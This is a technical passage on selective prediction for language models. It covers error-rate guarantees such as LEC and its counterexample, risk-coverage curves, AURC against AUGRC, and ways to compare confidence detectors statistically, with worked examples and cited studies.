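Thresholds deserve caution when a method rarely finds one. With a 5% ceiling on CommonsenseQA, only 14 splits gave a threshold for Vicuna-13B, and their average error rate was 5.5%. The 95% guarantee counts a split without a threshold as a success, so if only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold, five of those 14 could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold.

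### Three promises that sound alike

"At most 2% errors" can mean that at most 2% of the released answers are wrong. SGR, COIN and confidence-interval calibration guarantee this, with a stated confidence, for the threshold the operator actually uses.

It can also mean at most a 2% chance that any given question leads to a released error, which limits generalized risk. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed such a method for language models, called conformal abstention. This guarantee is much weaker for someone who reads only released answers, because a system that answers 1% of questions and gets them all wrong still meets the 2% limit.

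Generalized risk never rises with the threshold, so a simple rule can limit it. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the general form. For n graded answers, of which a threshold releases w wrong ones, the operator picks the loosest threshold with

(w + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ceiling

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next question also produces a released error. With 1,000 graded answers and a 2% ceiling, the system may release up to 19 wrong answers. Detector A could then keep about 670 right answers, compared with 480 to 520 under a 2% ceiling on selective risk.

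This rule also gives a third kind of guarantee, a limit that holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If nine calibration sets in ten led to a risk of 1% and the tenth to 11%, with equal coverage, the average would be 2%, but an operator who drew the tenth set would have a risk of 11% and no way to tell. The average is also taken over future questions, whereas SGR's 95% confidence refers only to the draw of the calibration set.

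None of the three promises covers each topic or group of users separately.

### LEC's limit on average

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, aim for an average limit on selective risk, without the extra caution of a confidence bound. LEC stands for "linear expectation constraints". Each wrong answer released adds 1 − α to a running total, where α is the ceiling, and each right answer released subtracts α. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less, which is the same as requiring

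(w + 1) ÷ m ≤ α

With a 2% ceiling, detector A passes when it catches 190 wrong answers, because 11/610 is 1.8%. It keeps 600 right answers, the same number as under the naive rule.

The paper assumes only that the calibration and future questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. On CommonsenseQA with a 10% ceiling on the error rate, LEC kept 64% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers and 25% of Vicuna-13B's, compared with 60% and 14% for COIN. Averaged over 100 splits, the error rate stayed below the ceiling wherever the method found a threshold.

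However, the claimed guarantee is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample, found after examining 33 settings. When the answers are ranked from most to least confident, the first 10% are right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. Releasing the first 10% therefore gives a true selective risk of zero, releasing the first 20% gives 50%, and releasing the first 60% gives 17%. A sample of only 25 graded answers may contain too few from the first wrong group, and LEC may then choose a threshold with a true risk above the ceiling. With a 20% ceiling, LEC's exact average risk is 20.8%.

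The proof wrongly treats the new question as exchangeable with the graded ones, even though LEC chose the threshold using only the graded ones. The rule for generalized risk avoids this problem because adding another question to the calibration set could only loosen its threshold or leave it unchanged, whereas selective risk can rise or fall.

The excess in the counterexample is small, but Wang, Ye and colleagues also saw LEC's error rate exceed its ceiling in 21 of 60 combinations of model, question set and ceiling, 13 of them on TriviaQA. The largest excess came with a 5% ceiling, when LEC released only 2.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 7.3% of those were wrong.

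### Paying for the search

Several methods calculate how much the search for a threshold can add to the average risk. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that for a fixed list of thresholds, this excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis can remove the excess for this kind of rule.

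Angelopoulos measures the stability of the chosen threshold by K, the largest number of places it moves in the ranking when the operator removes one graded answer. With a 10% ceiling, 1,000 graded answers and an average K of 10, his formula adds 1.8 percentage points to the ceiling. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that the underlying argument requires dividing such an allowance by coverage, so at 50% coverage it would be 3.6 points. The operator also has to estimate K, and the estimate has no general guarantee.

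Their own method, stability-compensated calibration, begins with a threshold that is safe by some margin. The margin is

coverage × (ceiling − true selective risk)

A separate set of graded answers gives a cautious estimate of the margin. The method then uses the final calibration set to loosen the threshold, but only past a limited number of answers. In the better of its two versions, that number is roughly the margin times the size of the final set, divided by one minus the ceiling. The margin would cover the added errors even if every added answer were wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, with a 20% ceiling, the margin was about 0.08 and the final set had 2,738 answers, so the threshold could move past about 280 of them.

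With 95% probability over the data used to estimate the margin, the selective risk, averaged over final calibration sets, is at or below the ceiling. This guarantee requires independent questions from one distribution and separate sets of graded answers for estimating the margin and for final calibration.

The paper compares its method with a version of an older one, Learn then Test. This version takes 20 thresholds fixed beforehand, computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each with δ/20, and picks the loosest threshold that passes. The next table gives coverage for Qwen2.5-32B with a 10% error ceiling, with the error rate among released answers in brackets. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

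| Questions | LEC | Stability-compensated | 20 fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 99.9% (4.7%) | 91.1% (2.2%) | 99.6% (4.6%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% (9.9%) | 58.0% (3.6%) | 79.3% (8.1%) |
| TriviaQA | 38.7% (10.2%) | 0% | 29.2% (7.6%) |

The fixed thresholds released more answers than stability-compensated calibration in 51 of the 60 combinations, and fewer in six. The methods in the last two columns used the same number of graded answers. The guarantee for fixed thresholds is also more useful to the operator, because it applies to the threshold in use rather than to an average. On this evidence, an operator has little reason to choose stability-compensated calibration, which is more complicated.

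The grader can matter more than any of these choices, because a ceiling limits only what the grader counts as an error. With a 10% error ceiling, Dong and Shinnou released 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on TriviaQA, while using the 20 fixed thresholds released only 3%. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose wording was similar enough to the reference and found 12.5% of the model's answers wrong. Wang, Ye and colleagues required a match with a listed answer, after minor clean-up, and found 55% wrong. The experiments may also differ in other ways.

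### Sending flagged questions to a second model

Wang, Aniri and colleagues extend LEC to two models. The system releases the first model's answer if its score passes one threshold. Otherwise the second model answers, and the system releases that answer if its score passes a second threshold. If neither score passes, the system gives no answer. The method tries pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that releases the most calibration answers while the running total for the whole system is −1 or less.

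With a 15% ceiling on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone released an average of 3,338 right answers, Llama-3.1-8B alone released 3,080, and the two together released 3,452. With a 5% ceiling, Qwen alone had no usable threshold, and the pair released 1,776 right answers, the same as Llama alone, so Qwen apparently contributed nothing. The guarantee for pairs relies on the same faulty step as the guarantee for single models.

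Capping the error rate among the first model's released answers doesn't cap the error rate of a system that passes flagged questions to a second model. Wang, Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer CommonsenseQA questions with that first error rate capped at 20%. They sent the flagged questions, about a third of the total, to Qwen2.5-32B and released its answers unchecked. Of the answers kept from the smaller model, 8.0% were wrong. The error rate over all questions was 16.1%, which implies that the larger model got about a third of the flagged questions wrong. The larger model alone would have gotten 16.0% of all questions wrong, so the two models together were almost as accurate while using the larger one for only about a third of the questions.

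## Drawing the trade-off curve and summarising it

A detector's results at one threshold are of little use to people who may run it at another. Someone developing a detector, or choosing one before deciding how serious an error is, needs to see how it performs at every threshold. Two kinds of curve show this, and both are drawn from the same list of graded answers, sorted by score.

### The catch-against-keep curve

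The trade-off curve has the catch rate on the vertical axis and the share of right answers flagged, which is one minus the keep rate, on the horizontal axis. The threshold starts below every score and rises past one answer at a time. In the running example, each wrong answer it passes raises the catch rate by 1/200, and each right answer lowers the keep rate by 1/800. The curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Statisticians call it the ROC curve, for "receiver operating characteristic".

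The table gives points on this curve for detectors A and B, a detector that scores at random, and a perfect one:

| Catch rate | Right answers flagged by A | By B | By a random order | By a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 15% | 27.5% | 90% | 0% |
| 95% | 25% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| 98% | 35% | 42.5% | 98% | 0% |
| 99% | 40% | 45% | 99% | 0% |
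| 99.5% | 45% | 47.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 85% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The random order follows the diagonal. The perfect order goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

The area under this curve is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Each step to the right moves the threshold past one right answer, and the curve's height there is the share of wrong answers that score lower. The average height is therefore the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Joining the table's points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.934 for A and 0.880 for B. Of the 160,000 possible pairs, A puts about 10,500 in the wrong order and B about 19,200. These figures are approximate because the straight lines assume that right and wrong answers are evenly mixed between adjacent rows.

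### The risk-coverage curve

The second curve plots selective risk against coverage for the same thresholds. The formulas in the first section turn a catch rate and a keep rate into these two figures. They also work backwards, which helps when a paper reports only the risk-coverage curve. With error rate e, catch rate c and keep rate k,

c = 1 − selective risk × coverage ÷ e

k = (1 − selective risk) × coverage ÷ (1 − e)

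For example, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew the risk-coverage curve of a classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-100 pictures. The classifier's error rate was about 29% at full coverage and 6% at 50% coverage. At 50% coverage, the score therefore caught about 90% of the errors and kept 66% of the right answers.

Here are the curves for A and B:

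| Wrong answers caught (of 200) | A's coverage | A's selective risk | B's coverage | B's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | 88% | 11.4% | 84% | 11.9% |
| 160 | 76% | 5.3% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 180 | 70% | 2.9% | 60% | 3.3% |
| 190 | 61% | 1.6% | 53% | 1.9% |
| 196 | 52.4% | 0.8% | 46.4% | 0.9% |
| 198 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 44.2% | 0.5% |
| 199 | 44.1% | 0.2% | 42.1% | 0.2% |
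| 200 | 12% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

A random order gives a flat line at 20%, because withholding answers at random leaves the error rate unchanged. The perfect order described earlier gives a curve that stays at zero up to 80% coverage, then climbs to 20% at full coverage.

A perfect detector, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, sets the limit for any detector on the same answers, so that limit is worth calculating before comparing detectors. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing patients with very rare diseases. The best model's first guess was right in 4.6% of cases. If a perfect detector released 10% of those guesses, only 46% of the released guesses would be right. A hospital that wanted 50% at that release rate would need a better model rather than a better detector.

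### Why the left end is jagged

At low coverage, selective risk has a small denominator. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong and the next two are right, the curve starts at 100%, then falls to 50% and 33%. A's most confident error is the 121st answer from the top, so its curve stays at zero for the first 120 answers, jumps to 0.8% at the 121st, and falls to 0.2% by the 441st, just before the next error.

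Most of this is due to chance. If the true risk among a detector's best answers is 1%, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the top ten is wrong, which would make the measured risk at that point at least 10%. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that the curve may be incomplete near zero coverage, where a sample can have no accepted answers to measure.

A rise at the left end can also be real. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows the curve for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an image classifier whose risk never falls below 5% and rises as coverage shrinks. Its most confident answers were wrong more often than its moderately confident ones. Rescaling the logits before computing the confidence score fixed this without retraining, and the classifier could then reach 2% risk at 55.3% coverage. One way to tell a real rise from noise is to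 put a confidence bound, such as Clopper-Pearson, around the risk at a few coverage levels chosen beforehand.

Generalized risk has no such trouble, because in the running example each error lifts its curve by 1/1,000 wherever it comes.

### Four areas

People who want to rank many detectors usually reduce each curve to one number. Four are common:

| Measure | What it averages | Perfect order | Random order | A | B |
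|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | catch rate, as the share of right answers flagged goes from 0 to 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.934 | 0.880 |
| AURC | selective risk, as coverage goes from 0 to 100% | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Excess AURC | the same, minus the perfect order's AURC | 0 | 0.179 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| AUGRC | generalized risk, as coverage goes from 0 to 100% | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.039 |

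AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. A higher AUROC is better, while the other three should be low. The figures for A and B again assume an even mix of answers between the table's rows.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced excess AURC so that people could compare detectors across different tasks. The perfect order's AURC is about

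e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With e at 0.2 this gives 0.021. Subtracting it was meant to remove the effect of the model's own error rate.

Excess AURC still depends partly on the error rate, e. A random order always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its excess AURC is −(1 − e) × ln(1 − e). In Geifman and colleagues' experiments, the softmax score had an excess AURC of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.100 on ImageNet, and they took the gap as a sign that the measure captures how hard a task is. Their classifiers had error rates of 6.4% and 30.4%, at which a random score would have an excess AURC of 0.06 and 0.25, so some of the gap comes from the difference in error rates. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a further step, rescaling AURC so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one 1. On that scale, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.14.

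### Ties, and other ways to get a different area

Some detectors give many answers the same score. AUROC counts a right and a wrong answer with tied scores as half, because moving the threshold past a tied group moves the ROC curve diagonally, up and to the right.

AURC has no such fixed rule, and software differs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that one widely used program treated every answer as a separate threshold even when scores were equal, so the order within a tied group was arbitrary. A detector that gives all 1,000 answers in the running example the same score can't rank them, so its AURC should be 0.20. But the program would report 0.02, the value for a perfect order, if it happened to read the right answers first, and 0.52 if it read the wrong ones first.

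A second program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that the detector could reach, which favoured detectors that gave many answers the same top score. Jaeger and colleagues' own version plots one point for each distinct score and holds the risk constant from the lowest reachable coverage down to zero. Excess AURC is calculated from AURC, so it also depends on how the program handled ties. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) assumes that there are no ties, which is unsafe for stated confidence.

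*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) calculates AUGRC by averaging over every possible order within a tied group. This has the same effect as counting each tied pair as half in AUROC.

AURC values from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) split its images into five parts and computed AURC both by averaging the five separate areas and by pooling all the predictions into one curve. The two results can differ noticeably because each part was recalibrated separately, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in all five.

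### The case against AURC

AURC became the usual summary in research on selective classification, and Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the main measure. Three of them later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors and proposes AUGRC instead.

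Their toy example has three detectors that each rank 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the second has a better AURC. The third has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first, yet its AURC is still better than the first's. The first detector's AURC is worse because of a single error near the top of its ranking.

The following invented lists behave in the same way. Position 1 is the most confident answer:

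| List | Positions of the wrong answers (of 20) | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 10, 14, 16, 18 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.081 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 8, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 75% | 0.65 | 0.137 | 0.096 |

A threshold can catch three of the four errors in List 1 without losing a right answer, yet the list has the worst AURC, at 0.195. The error ranked first contributes 0.180 of that.

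The weights follow from the definitions. With n answers, an error at position r counts towards selective risk at every coverage from r answers upwards, as one part in r, then one part in r + 1, and so on. It adds

(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

to AURC. Towards generalized risk it always counts as one part in n, so it adds

(n − r + ½) ÷ n²

to AUGRC. For the 1,000 answers in the running example, this comes to:

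| Position of the error | Adds to AURC | Adds to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
| 121st (A's most confident error) | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| 501st | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 901st | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An error in the most confident answer counts twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking for AUGRC, and eleven times as much for AURC. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the sample grows, the AURC weight approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers that score no higher. These weights average 1 but grow without limit as G approaches 1. The most confident tenth of the answers carries 33% of the total weight in AURC, compared with 19% in AUGRC.

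Suppose three of A's most confident errors moved to the top of its ranking and nothing else changed. A's AURC would rise from 0.036 to about 0.053, worse than B's 0.047, while its AUGRC would rise only from 0.031 to 0.032. Three answers out of 1,000 would therefore reverse the AURC comparison. The most confident "errors" are also the most likely to be grading mistakes (see the section on grading).

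On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the detector MCD-PE had a better AURC than DG-Res, even though DG-Res had higher accuracy and ranked its answers better. DG-Res used a score for holding back an answer, which the classifier learned during training. MCD-PE ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measured the entropy of the averaged prediction. Four of the 446 errors with DG-Res produced the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. The researchers found that both detectors' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Among 13 detectors, DG-Res came eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while MCD-PE came fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

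They then ranked the 13 detectors on six image data sets, averaging the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. This result somewhat overstates the difference. In the paper's rankings on the original test sets, without resampling, the same three detectors lead by both measures on three of the data sets. The researchers had also tuned some of the detectors separately for each measure. With the same settings for both, the same three lead on four of the six. The measures do disagree in practice, but often about the order of detectors with similar scores.

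### What AUGRC measures

AUGRC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer is wrong and gets released when the threshold is set at the score of another randomly chosen answer.

This can happen in two ways. If the first answer is right and the second wrong, the system releases the wrong one only if it scores higher, which has a probability of 1 − AUROC. If both are wrong, the second scores higher half the time. With acc for the model's accuracy, this gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive:

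AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² ÷ 2

For A this is 0.066 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 ÷ 2, or about 0.031. For B it is 0.120 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 ÷ 2, or about 0.039. Averaged over all levels of coverage, wrong answers accepted with A make up 3.1% of all answers, compared with 3.9% for B.

The second part of the sum, 0.02, is the lowest AUGRC that any detector could reach with this model. It is the same for both detectors because they score the same answers, so AUGRC always ranks detectors that share a model in the same order as AUROC and adds nothing to the comparison.

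AUGRC becomes useful when the detectors being compared come with different model answers. This can happen because some detectors change the model, for instance by requiring a different kind of training. AUROC can then mislead. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method can raise its AUROC by making the model worse, if the new errors are easy to detect. Suppose a new version of A makes the model get 100 more questions wrong, taken at random from those it got right, and gives all 100 the lowest scores. AUROC improves from 0.934 to 0.956, but AUGRC worsens from 0.031 to 0.054 because accuracy has dropped to 70%.

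A metric that combines accuracy and ranking in one number fixes how much each counts relative to the other. Near A's values, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC as much as raising AUROC by 1.5 points. This ratio follows from giving every level of coverage the same weight, rather than from how much harm an error or a lost answer does.

### Averaging over the part that matters

Someone who needs very low risk could defend the heavy weights AURC gives to errors near the top of the ranking, because those errors get through at almost every threshold, including the strict ones that such a user would choose. Errors in the middle get through only at looser thresholds. Selective risk is also the measure relevant to a patient whose result the system has released. Traub and colleagues accept it for that purpose at a fixed threshold and object only to averaging it over all thresholds.

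Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, studied a task of this kind, grading eye photographs for damage from diabetes. A patient whose severe case is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to another examination. At each level of coverage, they measured the share of severe cases among the retained photographs that the model called safe, and summarised the resulting curve by the area under it.

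But AURC is also a poor guide for cautious users. About 82% of A's AURC comes from coverage above 76%, where more than 5% of the released answers are wrong. A cautious user would never operate in that range. A scores better than B on AURC, but B is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than 40 right answers to stop one error.

A more direct remedy is to average over only the levels of coverage that someone might use. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. Up to 40% coverage, B releases no errors, while A releases one at most thresholds, so B has the lower partial area. Between 40% and 80%, A has the lower generalized risk, averaging 1.5% compared with 2.9% for B. A single area can't show that the curves cross in this way.

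Researchers have also cut the curve at other points. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* describes a measure that stops at a coverage equal to the model's accuracy (80% in the running example), beyond which even a perfect detector would have to release errors. Its tests use macro-F1, a score that gives every category equal weight, instead of accuracy, so the cut-off can fall elsewhere. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, cap the weight of every answer above a chosen score, arguing that the order among very confident answers seldom means much. They use the cap to train classifiers. In evaluation, it would hide the errors that a cautious user cares about. Phillips and colleagues supplement excess AURC with a measure based on risk targets. They set a threshold for each target in a chosen range and average the distance between each target and the selective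 risk on test answers.

Partial areas are based on fewer errors, so they vary more from sample to sample. Up to 40% coverage, the comparison of A and B depends on a single answer. Anyone reporting a partial area should also fix the range before seeing the curves, because otherwise it is easy to pick the range where a favoured detector wins.

### How many grades it takes to choose

Choosing the more accurate of two models requires grading only the questions they answer differently, because when they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. Kuboyama shows that this shortcut fails for AUGRC. Suppose two models give the same answers to two questions but rank them in opposite orders by confidence. If only one answer is wrong, the model that ranked it higher has the higher AUGRC, so comparing the models also requires grading answers on which they agree.

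A and B are an example, since they score the same answers. If a wrong answer is 121st in A's ranking and 700th in B's, it raises A's AUGRC relative to B's by (700 − 121) ÷ 1,000², or 0.0006. A right answer adds nothing. A grader can start with the answers whose positions differ most and keep track of the highest and lowest values that A's AUGRC minus B's could still take. Once both values have the same sign, the grader knows which score to choose and can stop.

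Kuboyama applied this method to 108 comparisons on nine data sets, each between four or eight simple classifiers. Grading every case on which the classifiers disagreed, about 21% of the total, was enough to settle every choice by accuracy, but it settled none by AUGRC. One can also tell from the rankings alone, before grading anything, that a budget is too small to settle a comparison by AUGRC. Grading 10% of the cases was too little for all 108 comparisons, and grading 20% was too little for 96. Even someone who knew in advance which cases to grade would have needed to grade 56% to 57% of all cases on average.

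Ten further comparisons more closely resemble the task of choosing a detector. Each used three confidence scores to rank the same set of an image classifier's predictions on 10,000 pictures. Finding the score with the lowest AUGRC required 68% to 91% of the labels. Finding any score with an AUGRC within 0.0005 of the lowest required 50% to 67%. For comparison, the AUGRCs of A and B differ by 0.009.

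The order of grading helped most when there were only two scores to compare. In 54 such comparisons on the nine data sets, starting with the cases where the rankings differed most required 64% of the labels on average, compared with 85% for a random order. But Kuboyama proved that if the rankings are unrelated to each other and to the errors, any method that requires certainty needs almost every label in a large sample, whatever the grading order.

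Certainty here means that no combination of the remaining grades, however unlikely, could change the winner. A random sample can support a choice with 95% confidence from fewer grades when the difference between detectors is large. Kuboyama's certainty also covers only the graded collection, so the detector with the lowest AUGRC on those answers may not have the lowest on the questions users ask next.

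## Comparing two detectors at the same operating point

An area under a curve averages over thresholds that an operator may never use. An operator who already has a target, such as catching 90% of wrong answers, can compare the detectors at that target instead:

1. State the target before looking at any results, including which rate both detectors must meet.
2. Set each detector's own threshold on the calibration set, using the same rule for both.
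3. Apply the two thresholds unchanged to fresh graded answers.
4. Compare the detectors on the other rate.

When both detectors catch 90% of the wrong answers, detector A keeps 85% of the right answers and detector B keeps 72.5%. Each detector needs its own threshold because a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as a score of 0.7 from the other.

The target has to be set before the comparison because which detector does better can depend on it. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) give an example in *pROC*, a paper on software for ROC curves. They compare a neurological scale and a blood protein as predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. When specificity is at least 90%, the areas under the two curves are almost the same, at 3.1% and 3.0% of the whole plot. When sensitivity is at least 90%, the areas are 4.3% and 1.4%, a difference that chance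 would rarely produce. The researchers needed high specificity, so for them the comparison was a tie, but someone who picked the region after seeing the results could have reported a clear win.

*Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* shows how to set the thresholds. It compares neural networks that look for plus disease, a sign of serious eye disease in premature babies. For each network, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms while still catching at least 90% of the cases in 634 development images. They fixed these thresholds before testing the networks on 98 images of other babies.

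The usual confidence intervals for catch and keep rates are too optimistic when the same answers are used to set the threshold and measure the rates. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a study of antibody tests, notes that exact intervals for these rates require separate data for setting the threshold. Its researchers used the same data for both, so they limited the problem by considering only a few thresholds, spaced at regular steps above the average for negative samples.

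On fresh answers, the two detectors will rarely catch exactly the target 90% of errors. Suppose A's threshold catches 88% of the new errors and keeps 86% of the right answers, while B's catches 92% and keeps 69.5%. Part of the gap in keep rates comes from B's stricter threshold. An operator who knows how many right answers one error cancels out can still compare total scores. If that number is nine, A scores 472 points per 1,000 answers and B scores 412. An operator who doesn't know it can read both keep rates off the fresh curves at exactly 90% of errors caught. This compares how well the detectors rank answers, but leaves out how well each threshold carries over to new answers.

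### Equal coverage, equal catch rate or equal risk

The operator can hold any of three rates equal. The table applies each version to A and B, using the 1,000 answers in the running example:

| Held equal | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 60% | If both flag the same number of answers, which releases fewer errors? | about 9 errors | 20 errors |
| Catch rate of 90% | If both stop the same share of errors, which loses fewer right answers? | 120 lost | 220 lost |
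| Selective risk of at most 2% | Which can release more answers within the ceiling? | 610 released | 530 released |

Two detectors can be compared at equal coverage, equal catch rate or equal selective risk. These options correspond to three of the targets described earlier: a limit on flagged answers, a minimum catch rate and a limit on selective risk. Equal coverage is the easiest to arrange because the operator can set it by counting scores, without grading any answers.

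When both detectors score the same answers, comparing them at equal coverage or equal catch rate gives a clear winner. At equal coverage, the detector that releases fewer errors must also release more right answers. At equal catch rate, both release the same number of errors, so the one that keeps more right answers also has higher coverage and lower selective risk. But under a risk ceiling, the detector with higher coverage may release more errors. At a 2% error rate, a system that answers 900 questions releases 18 wrong answers, while one that answers 100 releases two.

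Comparing detectors at an equal catch rate works badly when the answers come from different models. If a better model makes 100 errors instead of 200, and both detectors catch 90% of errors, the system releases 10 errors instead of 20. The equal catch rates hide that improvement, but a comparison at equal coverage or an equal risk ceiling would show it.

Comparing detectors at only one or two coverage levels can miss a point where their curves cross. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention on scientific questions, reports selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Detector A beats detector B at both levels, so reporting only those two would hide B's lead at low coverage.

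### How certain is the difference?

Both detectors score the same questions, so most of the luck in drawing those questions affects them equally. Suppose that, at a catch rate of 90%, detectors A and B both keep 570 of the 800 right answers and both flag another 110. A alone keeps 110, and B alone keeps ten. A's lead of 100 answers, or 12.5 percentage points, comes entirely from the 120 answers on which they disagree. With the thresholds held fixed, a 95% interval that accounts for the shared questions is about 12.5 ± 2.5 points. Treating the results as coming from separate samples would widen it to ± 4.0 points.

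McNemar's test uses the same idea, comparing the 110 answers that only A keeps with the 10 that only B keeps. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* applies the test to an AI and an emergency doctor who read the same chest X-rays. The paper also calculates intervals by resampling the patients 10,000 times.

This kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, can include the uncertainty in the thresholds:

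1. Draw questions at random from the calibration set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Keep each question's grades and both detectors' scores together.
2. Set both thresholds again on this new set.
3. Resample the fresh test questions in the same way, apply the new thresholds and record the difference between the detectors.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

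The second step matters because a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the 200 wrong answers in a calibration set could easily have a true catch rate of 88% or 92%. At those rates, A would keep about 86% or 81% of the right answers. An interval that treats the thresholds as exact omits this uncertainty and can make a difference due to chance look real.

Robin and colleagues' software does something similar with a single set of graded cases. It resamples the cases, rebuilds both curves each time and compares them at a chosen catch rate or keep rate. They warn that an interval for a fixed threshold measures something different from an interval for a fixed rate. For the neurological scale, the intervals at one threshold were 26% to 54% for sensitivity and 89% to 99% for specificity. With specificity held at 90%, the interval for sensitivity was 33% to 69%. *New Confidence Intervals*, by Qin, Hsu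 and Zhou, gives formulas for the difference between two sensitivities at a fixed specificity.

If several questions rely on the same document, the resampling should draw whole documents, because errors on those questions are likely to occur together. The chest X-ray study likewise drew whole patients instead of separate findings when it pooled eight kinds of finding.

The bootstrap works poorly at the extremes. If a detector catches all 200 wrong answers in a test, it also catches every wrong answer in every resample, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bootstrap intervals too often miss the true value when samples are small and rates are high, and proposes adding a small number of invented cases, called pseudo-counts. When the threshold is set to catch every wrong answer,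 the comparison also depends on whether a resample includes A's highest-scoring error. Only about 63% of resamples do, and B keeps more right answers in those, while A keeps more in most of the others.

### A point against a curve

Some models learn in training when to say "I don't know", which makes them hard to compare with a model that answers everything and has a detector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong but only 4.95% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right.

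Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold. The second model might also reach 99% if it released only its most confident 5%. The measures also treat abstentions differently. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error. The share of questions answered wrongly treats it as no worse than a right answer, so a model could improve that share by withholding answers at random. Some studies subtract this share from overall accuracy, which scores an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

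A detector that scores every answer gives a risk-coverage curve, because the operator can put the threshold anywhere, while a model trained to decide whether to answer gives only one coverage and one risk. Zhang and colleagues therefore read the detector's risk at the trained model's coverage.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the training reward would produce more operating points. Their method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining. When abstaining also scored −1, the model answered almost everything. Raising that reward to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, although by Chow's rule the model should then have withheld only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. Further increases had little consistent effect. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, but coverage varied by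 less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, coverage rose slightly with the strictest threshold, from 19.5% to 23.2%.

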